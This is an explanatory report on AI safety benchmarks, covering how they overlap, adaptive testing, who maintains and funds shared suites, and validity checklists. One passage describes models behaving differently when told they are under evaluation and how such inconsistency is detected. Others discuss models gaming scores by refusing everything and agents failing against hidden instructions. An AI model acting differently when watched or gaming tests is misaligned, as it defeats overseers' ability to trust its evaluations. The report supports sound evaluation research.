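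HarmBench has a similar problem with its 100 copyright prompts, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Ai2 found these much less aligned with safety than the rest. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed HELM Safety's results for 81 models. Ability on plain harmful requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on requests with more context, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright prompts, probably because a model can pass a copyright prompt by not having memorised the song.

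Stewart's team also checked whether a single ability could account for HarmBench's results. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. A statistical model with separate abilities for plain, contextual and copyright prompts made clearly better predictions than any model with one ability. Removing the copyright prompts made this advantage much smaller but did not eliminate it. A total HarmBench score therefore combines at least two abilities, and two AI models with the same total may have different weaknesses.

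Desai's study is also the best evidence against the idea that most safety benchmarks duplicate each other. It grouped 39 safety benchmarks by the quality they were supposed to measure, and benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly. The team suggests that benchmark makers define these qualities inconsistently.

Random error also lowers correlations, so a weak correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures something new. A benchmark whose scores were pure noise would have a correlation of about zero with every other benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same quality, but each is so noisy that its scores would correlate at only 0.6 with those from a repeat run. Their correlation with each other would then also be about 0.6.

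### Ten prompts instead of hundreds

If many items give the same information, a much shorter test should rank models in nearly the same order. Adaptive testing shortens a test by starting with a rough estimate of a model's ability and choosing the item that would give the most information at that level. It updates the estimate after each answer before choosing the next item, so different models get different items.

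Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten such items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random items. The resulting rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks at 0.92 to 0.94, at 1 to 3 per cent of the cost. But with 50 items, random selection estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Much of the saving therefore comes from using fewer prompts.

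*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reduction. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a ranking that correlated with the full one at 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. On HarmBench, random prompts did just as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random prompts did better, reaching a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000.

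Items that do little to rank models can still help to catch one that behaves inconsistently. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones is suspicious, even if its total score is normal. Fonseca Rivera's team tested this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be extremely cautious. When only some prompts included this message, a check for unlikely patterns of answers caught at least 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of normal models. When every prompt included it, the check caught only 35 per cent, because the model looked like an ordinary strict one. Also comparing the model with its earlier results raised detection to at least 94 per cent in every case. Models that had learned to hide their behaviour might be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

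### Does overlap mean there are too many benchmarks?

Two benchmarks that rank current models similarly may rank future models differently. WMDP, for example, is meant to test methods that remove dangerous knowledge, but its scores closely follow capability because most capable models know a lot of biology. If a developer used such a method successfully on a very capable model, that model would not fit the correlation, and WMDP was meant to identify such models. Better training could also weaken the link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

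Even adding existing models can change the correlation between two benchmarks. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing to do harm, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, roughly what chance would produce for two unrelated tests. Estimates from 192 models are much steadier, but an item's difficulty still depends on which models took the test. In a post also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera's team says that future models will need their own calibration.

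Rare but serious harms are a stronger reason to keep items that seem redundant. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, five of them about nerve agents, and a new model fails only those five. A random sample of ten prompts would miss all five about 95 per cent of the time. An adaptive test selects prompts that distinguished between earlier models, so it would never choose these five if every earlier model had refused them.

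The real studies have the same limitation. Fonseca Rivera's team removed 188 items before the main analysis because they lacked usable answers or every model got the same result. This makes sense for comparing those models, but if a new model failed on a prompt that every earlier model had refused, that failure would matter. Six prompts may be enough to rank models on AIR-Bench 2024, but they can't cover its 314 categories of risk.

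Eight benchmarks also cannot represent the whole field. They are less than 4 per cent of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed. Five of the eight are about refusing harmful requests, where overlap is most likely, and none tests agents. Desai's 39 benchmarks are more varied, but the team left out multi-turn benchmarks and those that require human judges.

Safety benchmarks for agents seem to rank models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of these benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. They found a W of 0.10, equivalent to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm but had an attack success rate of 100 per cent on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hidden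 instructions. That rate is surprisingly high for recent models, so a problem with the scoring or setup may explain some of the difference in rankings.

Some agent benchmarks may also differ because their scores reflect incompetence as well as safety. In Wang's study, AgentHarm's score measured how much of each harmful task an agent completed, regardless of whether it refused. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did badly on the other two safety tests, was the safest of the 18 models by this measure. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to finish them. AgentHarm did agree with a chat-based test that used StrongREJECT's harmful prompts with jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after Wang's team adjusted for general knowledge, though with only 19 models the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

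## Would fewer, shared and funded benchmarks work better?

Shared benchmarks make models easier to compare, but only while someone keeps running and repairing them. Two of the best-known collections cut back in 2026. Stanford's HELM Safety stopped adding results to its leaderboard, and Inspect Evals, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped found, stopped accepting code for new tests. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is still expanding and has a detailed maintenance plan.

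"Consolidation" covers very different arrangements. HELM Safety ran the same five existing benchmarks on every model. MLCommons increased the number of benchmarks by writing a new one, AILuminate, which it runs itself. Inspect Evals puts other people's benchmarks into one software format so that anyone can run them. Most of these test ability, and of the roughly 110 on its main list, 15 are under "Safeguards" and six under "Scheming", with a few other safety tests elsewhere.

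| | HELM Safety | AILuminate | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 benchmarks | 24,000 prompts per language, on 12 kinds of hazard | More than 120 benchmarks |
| Who chooses the tests | Stanford researchers | MLCommons | Its maintainers until May 2026, authors since then |
| Who runs them | Stanford, until June 2026 | MLCommons | Anyone |
| Who repairs them | Volunteers | MLCommons | Generality Labs for older tests, authors for newer ones |
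| Who pays | Volunteers give their time | Sponsors | AISI and private donors in 2025 |
| Rule for retiring tests | None in its maintenance policy | Statistical checks on each prompt, still being built | None in its contribution guide |

### Who chooses the tests?

For HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues listed risks from companies' acceptable-use policies, then searched the SafetyPrompts catalogue and did their own survey to find benchmarks that covered them. They included HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work. But according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page on the leaderboard's data, HELM sends HarmBench's harmful requests directly, whereas the original benchmark wraps them in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge. A good HELM score on HarmBench therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, but is little evidence of how it handles jailbreaks.

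Contractors wrote AILuminate's first prompts to a specification. MLCommons (2026) now plans to take prompts from its staff, volunteers at member organisations, hired specialists and members of the public, all of whom would have to qualify first. It also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, and why it was included.

Inspect Evals used to be selective. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to established tests from credible sources that leading models haven't saturated, and calls for published results to check a new implementation against. It generally rules out an individual's test if nobody has published or adopted it. But since 8 May 2026, authors have kept new tests in their own repositories and added them to a register, which doesn't enforce these preferences.

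The register's checks cover whether a benchmark's code is set up to run, matches its description, and does anything dangerous, such as stealing passwords. Inspect Evals also asks authors to read its guidance on validity, but they don't have to follow it. An author whose benchmark resembles an existing one gets a warning but can still add it. The register makes benchmarks easier to find but also easier to publish, so it may well increase their number.

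Even a shared directory can contain different tests under one name. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, which covers more than Inspect Evals, has two entries for SWE-bench Pro, a programming test with 731 tasks. According to its description, one blocks access to GitHub and isolates the project's history so that agents can't look up the answers. The other's description mentions no such protection. Someone comparing two published scores would need to know which version each team ran.

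### Who runs the tests, and who uses the results?

HELM Safety grew from 24 models in November 2024 to 81 in version 1.17.0 of its leaderboard. Other organisations could use the results without running anything. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, took these scores from the leaderboard in November 2025 for an index of AI companies' safety:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
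|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the gap between GPT-5's average and Grok 4's. Without it, the six averages would all fall between 0.95 and 0.98. HarmBench alone could therefore have separated these models almost as well as the full suite of five benchmarks did.

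The index covered eight companies, but the leaderboard had no results for two of their models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, so only 15 of the 28 possible pairs of models could be compared. Such gaps will grow because HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers may fix significant bugs when they have time, but nobody will add new evaluations to the leaderboards. Developers can still run the five tests on their own models, although changes to outside services may break parts of the software.

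MLCommons runs AILuminate's official test itself. In each language, 12,000 prompts are public for practice and the other 12,000 are private. Thousands of harmful requests would normally set off a company's abuse controls, so MLCommons has agreements with companies to let its prompts through. These agreements could also let a company identify which requests belong to the test.

MLCommons grades a model by comparing its rate of violating answers with that of a reference system. If the reference system gives violating answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a model is "Poor" above 6 per cent, "Fair" between 3 and 6 per cent, "Good" between 1 and 3 per cent, and "Very Good" below 1 per cent. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate below 0.1 per cent whatever the reference system's rate. That is fewer than 12 violating answers to 12,000 prompts.

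Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models received grades of "Good" or "Very Good" on MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, and that every model tested did worse under jailbreaks. These grades show that AILuminate covers important models. They are weaker evidence that developers have adopted it, because MLCommons can test a public model even if its developer never uses the benchmark to make decisions.

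The best-documented users of Inspect Evals are evaluators rather than developers. Arcadia Impact, which managed the collection in 2025, lists AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, and the research organisations METR and RAND as users. An AISI researcher reports that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. Some reuse never produces a published score, such as when evaluators run familiar benchmarks to check that they have set up a new model correctly before the real tests begin.

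### What does upkeep cost, and who pays?

According to Arcadia Impact's autumn 2025 funding appeal, AISI was due to pay Arcadia £53,000 to maintain Inspect Evals from September to November. Arcadia had asked for enough to increase its staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3.0, but the contract would pay for only 1.2, partly because the budget now had to cover value-added tax.

The maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. To do so more than 80 per cent of the time, they needed at least 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week, and expected to have fewer than 45. Some tests had already stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a software library. Staff at AISI and CAISI also reported errors that didn't stop a test from running, such as badly configured tools, so users had to repeat quality checks themselves.

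Private donors then gave the $50,000 Arcadia had asked for, raising the three-month budget to about £90,000. One of them, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 but wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The collection has just over 90 benchmarks, so £90,000 for three months comes to about £1,000 per benchmark, or £4,000 a year. At that rate, maintaining all 210 safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review would cost about £840,000 a year, and maintaining ten would cost £40,000. The average is rough because an agent test needs far more work than a list of prompts, and the budget also covered adding benchmarks. Still, a funder seems much more likely to pay for ten shared tests than for 210 separate ones.

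It isn't clear that more money is available for new safety benchmarks than for old ones. The 2024 SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new benchmarks. Arcadia valued its work for AISI before September 2025 at about £110,000, including some related projects. Adding the autumn budget brings the total to £200,000 over 11 months, or about $270,000 at the exchange rate its figures imply. But the SafeBench prize money was a one-time offer, while Inspect Evals needs funding every year, and its main contract in autumn 2025 covered only three months. One competition and one collection also can't show how funders as a whole divide their money.

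Some public funding is available for existing datasets. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) point to a US National Science Foundation programme that explicitly supports data repositories in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, but they still regard incentives for upkeep as unsolved. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, has sought proposals on capability evaluations, which it thinks are not on track for the role people expect them to play. Improving evaluations doesn't necessarily mean maintaining old ones, so funders who want maintenance would do well to set money aside for it.

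AILuminate might get a steadier income. MLCommons is a non-profit with sponsors, and its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* invites further funding. MLCommons (2026) also announced a testing service that developers could use before releasing a model, with practice tests while they adjust it and an official test at the end. If MLCommons charges for this service, those who benefit from the benchmark's upkeep would help pay for it, but the benchmark would then depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests.

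Funding wasn't enough to make the old Inspect Evals model work. *About the Register* explains that the collection became too large to maintain as a single package. Tests need fixed versions of other software to give stable results, but two tests may need different versions of the same library, so they can't always be installed together. With the register, a change to one test can't break another, but authors have to maintain their own code again, and most get little reward for doing so.

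The older tests still have central support. According to the notes for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains them. It accepts code changes only from people it has already approved, but anyone can report a problem and submit records of a test run.

### Stewards, versions and retirement

Longjohn and colleagues recommend that every dataset have a named person who answers questions and deals with errors. They also want repositories to recruit curators who find expert reviewers, much as journal editors do. Reviewing a dataset could then count as academic service, but the system would still rely largely on volunteers. Solanke, who found most safety benchmark repositories stale, wants stewardship to count as part of a benchmark's quality.

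Version numbers matter because small changes can go unnoticed for years. Researchers used several conflicting copies of Iris, a famous dataset of flower measurements, so their published results weren't necessarily comparable. Fixing an error doesn't always help. The documentation for a German credit-risk dataset mixed up or misdescribed eight variables, including whether people owned or rented their homes. A researcher donated a corrected version in 2019, but the original had already spread widely.

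Inspect Evals has adopted some of these ideas. Each entry in its register points to an exact snapshot of the code, and reviewers notify any listed maintainers before accepting a change. Contributors should raise the version number of a test in the main collection whenever a change could affect its results.

Withdrawing a dataset also requires care. Longjohn's team describes a study of six prominent withdrawals, which found that the creators gave no reason for three of them. Researchers often keep using withdrawn datasets, so the team recommends leaving the original page online with an explanation. Inspect Evals does something similar for MATH, a set of competition problems, noting that the dataset was taken down after a copyright complaint.

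It is harder to decide when a benchmark has become too easy. Suppose HELM retired any test on which every leading model scored above 0.90. Given the scores above, HELM would keep only HarmBench. It would retire SimpleSafetyTests even though that test still distinguishes a weaker model from the best ones. Grok 4 scored 0.92 on its 100 prompts, about three standard errors below the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stanford AIMS, by contrast, marks HarmBench as saturated, although its scores in the table range from 0.40 to 0.98. A retirement rule has to define saturation before anyone can apply it consistently.

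MLCommons plans to retire individual prompts instead of whole tests. The planned process works like this:

1. Measure how well each prompt separates models, whether nearly every model now passes it, and whether it duplicates other prompts.
2. Replace weak prompts from a private reserve.
3. Check that the new set still covers all 12 hazards, with a suitable range of difficulty and language.
4. Ask contributors to write new prompts where there are gaps.

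This is the most complete retirement plan of the three, but MLCommons was still building the first parts of it in 2026. MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity under BenchRisk, a framework covering 57 ways a benchmark can fail, compared with a median of 5 for 26 benchmarks. The score is a good sign for the design, but AILuminate is too new to have shown that it lasts.

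A potential flaw in the plan is that a purely statistical rule, like an adaptive test, would drop prompts that every model so far has refused, even those about rare but serious harms. MLCommons could avoid this by keeping a fixed set of such prompts. These would also help people compare versions of the test, which is why school examiners repeat some questions from year to year.

Maintaining a benchmark also requires human review. MLCommons wants people to examine cases that are hard for its software judges to score, and to track how much of the prompt set qualified reviewers have checked. It cites Messing (2026), which attributes 44 to 61 per cent of the variation in safety measurements to disagreement between judges over individual items. If that is typical, new prompts without better judging would leave much of the variation in place.

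### The case against one dominant benchmark

If everyone reports scores on the same test, developers have a strong reason to improve those scores, whether or not their models become safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people compete on it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes related criticisms of benchmarks, including that fixed tests narrow researchers' goals and that models learn to exploit quirks in the data.

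HELM Safety's average would be fairly easy to exploit. A model that scored 0.97 on BBQ's multiple-choice questions but refused every prompt in the other four tests would average 0.88, higher than DeepSeek R1 or Grok 4, though almost nobody would want to use it. It would get full marks on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam. On XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts call for a refusal, it would get about 0.44, assuming no credit for refusing the rest.

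Private prompts make AILuminate harder to exploit. If a model's violation rate fell from 3 to 0.5 per cent on the practice prompts but only to 2 per cent on the private ones, the gap would suggest that the model had learned the practice set. But both sets follow the same specification, so a model could learn to recognise the general style of the test, do well on both, and still help someone who phrased a harmful request differently.

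A dominant test would also spread its makers' idea of harm. AILuminate's general safety test covers single exchanges and leaves out social bias, which MLCommons considers a hazard that needs longer context or repeated interactions. If this test replaced every other, developers would have less reason to look for bias. HELM Safety tests for bias, but its list of risks comes from AI companies' policies, which may neglect harms that matter more to other people, especially in countries where the companies do little business.

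The owner of such a test would have considerable power. MLCommons wants to turn AILuminate's results into a risk label that companies can use when choosing AI products to buy. The programme's backers include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI products. Whoever chooses the prompts, judges or reference system could therefore affect sales. If a new reference system had half the violation rate of the old one, some models would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without any change in their behaviour.

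MLCommons keeps the prompts private but publishes its methods and documents its decisions. Outsiders can therefore challenge a rule, but not an individual prompt they have never seen. Chouldechova and colleagues could object to a "harmful" request for dating-app tips only because they could read it. An independent panel with access to a sample of the private prompts would be a better safeguard than published rules alone.

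Owners can also cause problems by stopping work on a benchmark. When HELM moved to maintenance mode, everyone who relied on its official results stopped getting new ones, even though no company gained an unfair advantage. A second suite with different owners would have reduced the damage.

### Do rankings hold up when people reuse a test?

Evidence from image recognition supports heavy reuse more than Goodhart's law would suggest. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers competed for years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When a team later built a new test set the same way, models were less accurate on it, apparently because the new pictures were slightly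 harder, not because the models had adapted to the old ones.

The models' rankings stayed more consistent across datasets than their scores did. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but used noisy material from the web and was otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Accuracy changed from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar.

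If safety benchmarks behaved the same way, one well-used test could rank models reliably for years, even if its scores were poor estimates of real harm. Tests of plain refusal provide some support for this, since HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models similarly. But the rankings from the four agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared hardly agreed, so a buyer could learn very little from one about the others.

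The ImageNot experiment also differs from typical safety testing because it compared designs after retraining each of them on new data. A safety benchmark tests a finished model, including whatever its developer taught it about refusing. A developer who trains specifically for one safety test can move up its ranking without making the model safer elsewhere. ImageNet entrants could adapt to their test too, but they couldn't score well by refusing to answer, as a model can on some safety tests.

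Safety benchmarks also differ from image recognition in how answers are judged. In image recognition, someone labels each picture once, and every model is scored against that label. Noisy labels then do less damage than one might expect. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect just one label per item. A safety judge has to assess a new answer from every model, and may make more mistakes with one model's style than another's. Extra prompts would not remove that bias, so the case for human checks is stronger in safety.

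Changing the prompts regularly also has limits. Hardt's group studied dynamic benchmarks, in which people repeatedly look for new items that defeat the latest models and train models on them, and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds. AILuminate's planned rotation doesn't follow the same cycle, so the proof doesn't show that it will fail, but it is a reason to check whether new prompts lead to safer models.

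Safety decisions often require knowing how dangerous a model is, which even a perfectly stable ranking would not show. A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two chatbots, but not for a government deciding whether to allow either. AILuminate's grades partly avoid the problem of drifting scores by using the ratio of a model's violation rate to a reference system's. If harder prompts doubled both rates, a "Good" model would stay "Good". But an "Excellent" model at 0.08 per cent would rise to 0.16 per cent and lose its grade, because that grade has a fixed limit.

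Safety rankings conflict, which is a good reason to fund several shared tests for each kind of harm, with different owners. At the rough Inspect Evals rate, maintaining three tests for each of ten kinds of harm would cost about £120,000 a year. Running them on every important model would cost more, but developers would find it harder to train for all of them, and the comparisons could continue if one owner ran out of money.

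## Can reviewers and standards make benchmark authors show validity?

Conferences can make benchmark authors write about validity, but nobody has shown that this makes their benchmarks more valid. Researchers have published at least three detailed checklists since 2024, and NeurIPS rewrote its rules for benchmark papers in 2026. So far, studies have mostly measured effects on paperwork, such as whether authors supplied a licence, and on authors' and reviewers' opinions of the rules.

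### Three checklists compared

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks, including BBQ and TruthfulQA, against 46 criteria drawn from earlier research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. Bean's and Yu's teams later turned the findings of their reviews into checklists.

| | Reuel and colleagues | Bean and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
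|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 46 criteria | 8 recommendations, 27 items | 10 recommendations, 37 items |
| Written for | AI benchmarks in general | Language model benchmarks | Safety benchmarks |
| Main demand | Clear documentation and usable code | Evidence that the score reflects the quality named | A link between the score and harm in real use |
| Upkeep | A contact person, a way to report problems, and a code check within the past year | Private items for later tests | Numbered versions and a plan for updates |
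| Worked example | 24 benchmarks | GSM8K | AIR-Bench 2024 |

BetterBench gives 15 points for a criterion that a benchmark fully meets, 10 for one it partly meets, and 5 for one that its authors mention without meeting. Reuel's team considers an average of 10 reasonably good. GPQA, a science test, scored 11.0, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scored 5.5. A benchmark that met none of the criteria would score 5.0, almost as much as MMLU, if its authors mentioned them all.

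Implementation was the weakest area, averaging 6.1 compared with 10.7 for design. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy script for replicating their published results, and four more had one for only some of the results. These faults are fairly easy to fix. But Reuel and colleagues did not try to assess construct validity, so a benchmark could score well and still measure the wrong thing. They thought assessing it would take in-depth work by experts in each subject.

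Bean's checklist deals with validity directly. The team advises authors to use it while designing the benchmark, then publish their answers as an appendix and explain any item they skipped. Applied to GSM8K, the checklist showed that the makers had defined their subject clearly but had not analysed the models' errors or kept any questions private.

Yu's team applied its 37-item list to AIR-Bench 2024, which fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. The benchmark got full credit for defining its harms, stating whose values it used, and checking its judge against human judgments. It got no credit for error margins because it didn't include any.

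Bean and colleagues want authors to verify the quality and relevance of every item, while Yu and colleagues ask them to report any validation of synthetic prompts. Reading every prompt carefully might have caught AIR-Bench's question about an ordinary bank loan, which a model had to refuse to answer to get full marks.

Even people who write such standards can struggle to gather much evidence. For their trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu's team compared the software judge with an expert on 30 answers, and the two agreed exactly on 77 per cent. With so few answers, the true agreement rate could be from about 59 to 88 per cent.

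Validity standards could also add to the number of benchmarks. Bean and colleagues recommend new data over reused data because authors have more control over what new items measure and models are less likely to have seen them. *CRAwLeR* (2026) cites their recommendations when it criticises how earlier benchmarks chose their items and defined their subject. The criticism may be fair, but it also helps justify the new legal search benchmark that the paper presents.

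### A checklist applied to an invented benchmark

Suppose a team has 200 requests for phishing emails, 50 of them adapted from AdvBench, and presents each as a scene in a novel. The team runs each prompt once on each of five models, has a language model judge the answers, and calls the result a measure of safety. The table applies Bean's eight recommendations to this draft. **The hours are invented** and exclude computing costs.

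| Recommendation | What the team would do | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Define the quality | Claim to measure specific help with English phishing emails, not "safety", and list what the test leaves out, such as phone scams | 8 |
| Measure only that quality | Ask for harmless emails too, to identify models that just write badly; have two people label 200 answers to check the judge | 30 |
| Represent the task | Sample real phishing cases by type, read every prompt, and add two rewordings of each | 60 |
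| Explain reused data | Report the AdvBench items separately and compare them with the originals | 8 |
| Prepare for contamination | Search public training data for the prompts and keep a further 50 private | 16 |
| Use statistics | Add error margins, justify the number of prompts, and describe the people who labelled answers | 8 |
| Analyse errors | Read 100 answers that the judge called harmful and sort them by what went wrong | 16 |
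| Justify validity | Explain the choice of task and judge, compare the results with HarmBench's, and discuss the trade-offs | 24 |
| **Total** | | **170** |

The total is a little over four weeks of full-time work for one person. More than a third goes to finding and checking realistic prompts. The team could write plausible text for several of the other rows in an afternoon, without gathering any evidence.

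An easily completed item can reveal a problem that takes a lot of work to fix. Suppose the attack success rate is 15 per cent for one model and 20 per cent for another. With 200 prompts, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors, if the two sets of results are independent. The team would need about 900 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. It could write 700 more or, with no extra work, stop claiming that the first model is safer.

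The other two checklists would add different work. To satisfy Reuel's, the team would mostly need to tidy its code, write a script that reproduces the results, choose a licence and name a contact person. Yu's would require it to estimate how often people ask chatbots for phishing emails, justify a severity scale, and ask people affected by fraud whether the prompts reflect their experience. Yu and colleagues rate the frequency estimates and the work with affected communities as high effort.

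In the earlier invented comparison of careers, spending four more weeks on validity checks would lower a new benchmark's reward per week from 0.25 points to about 0.21, still above the 0.16 for a replication. The checks would make up for this loss if they raised the chance of acceptance from 50 to about 61 per cent. Whether they would raise it that much depends on what reviewers look for.

### What NeurIPS now asks for

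NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026. The track's chairs explained that scientific conclusions often depend as much on what researchers measure, and the assumptions they make in measuring it, as on model design. They still welcome new benchmarks "when scientifically justified", but don't define the phrase.

Authors must now state the claims their work supports, the assumptions behind those claims, and the work's limitations. For example, the phishing benchmark team might claim that a lower score means less usable help for fraudsters, assume that the test prompts resemble real requests, and admit that the benchmark tests only single exchanges in English. The chairs say that a large dataset without such an explanation would not give reviewers enough to judge.

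The NeurIPS call for papers also invites negative results, replications, stress tests of earlier evaluations, and studies of saturation. Chouldechova's rereading of supposedly harmful prompts would fit easily. This is a smaller change than the new name suggests, since the call lists audits of existing datasets among the work the track already accepted.

NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider the authors' claims in every submission. For a benchmark, reviewers should judge how rigorously the authors designed the task and chose the items, and whether the authors dealt with saturation. But the mandatory checks for benchmark papers cover anonymity, code and the files that describe any new dataset. None requires reviewers to confirm that the authors offered evidence of validity.

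Documentation rules are much easier to enforce than validity. The organisers rejected papers without review if they clearly lacked a valid metadata file, which describes a dataset in a standard format. A paper with a weak argument for validity still goes to reviewers, who may not notice the weakness.

The guidelines also say that answering "no" to some questions on the conference's own checklist is typically not a reason for rejection, and that authors should be rewarded for being open about limitations. This approach is sensible because punishing honest answers would encourage dishonest ones. It also means that authors can probably admit they have little evidence of validity and still get their paper accepted.

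It is too early to say whether the new rules changed what people submit or what reviewers accept. NeurIPS announced them before the year's first decisions, so the announcement has no figures on their effect. In 2025, 84 per cent of accepted papers introduced a new dataset. A lower share in 2026 would suggest a shift towards audits and analysis, though the wider scope may also have attracted papers that would otherwise have gone to the main track.

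### The metadata rule as a test case

In 2025 the NeurIPS track began requiring every dataset to have a metadata file in a format called Croissant. Authors could also fill in an optional "responsible AI" extension, which covers how they collected the data, known biases and sensitive content.

According to NeurIPS, most accepted papers included the required metadata, but few submissions used the extension. These were the gaps in the basic fields:

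| Field | Share missing |
|---|---|
| Dataset name | Under 1% |
| Web address | 3.5% |
| Description | 4.9% |
| Licence | 11.9% |
| Responsible AI fields | Few submissions included them |

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the basic fields automatically, but authors have to add the responsible AI fields themselves. More than 80 per cent of the accepted papers used one of four such sites. The basic fields may therefore be completed more often as much because they are easier to supply as because the conference requires them.

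The 2026 NeurIPS rules provide a better test because they also request the responsible AI fields, and reviewers of dataset papers have to check that these are complete. If most authors filled them in by hand, we could credit more of the result to the requirement itself.

NeurIPS gives reviewers an automated report on whether links work and the fields are present, but reviewers must judge whether the contents are adequate. A phishing benchmark with an uninformative entry under limitations, such as "may not cover all attacks", would pass the automated check. Validity is even harder to check this way because the evidence for it consists of experiments and arguments, which are hard to record in a form.

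### What governments ask for

Regulators could influence benchmarks that are never submitted to a conference, such as AdvBench and companies' in-house tests. A regulator that accepts test results as evidence of safety could reject results submitted without an argument for their validity.

The European Union's AI Act already calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", a phrase Bean and colleagues quote in an online summary of their review. That wording doesn't specify what makes a benchmark appropriate. A developer could argue that a test is appropriate because it is widely used, while a critic could demand evidence that it predicts harm.

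*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that identified nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including poor construct validity, misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming. The review advises policymakers, and benchmark authors don't have to follow it.

*EvalSafetyGap* also separates several kinds of evidence that a rule on validity would need to distinguish, including evidence that the tasks cover the subject, that scores agree with those from related tests, and that scores predict behaviour in real use. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model mainly needs the last kind, which is also the hardest to get before release.

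### Can authors fill in a checklist without evidence?

Reviewers and standards can make benchmark authors show validity, but Reuel and colleagues accept that developers might game their scores by meeting only the easy criteria. They reply that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. This is convincing for practical criteria such as listing a contact person, which is useful whatever the developer's motives, but less so for validity, because a completed checklist could persuade readers to trust a score that has no more evidence behind it than before.

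Authors may also believe they don't need to check their questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23 per cent reported no quality control. In several, the benchmark authors took questions from human exams and assumed they were sound, but *BenchMarker* found flaws in exam questions too.

One remedy is to require authors to publish the evidence along with the checklist. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results on individual items as well as total scores. For the phishing benchmark, the release would contain 1,000 rows, one for each model's answer to each prompt, with the judge's verdict and any human labels. Another team could then check the judge, recalculate the error margins and find prompts that every model passed.

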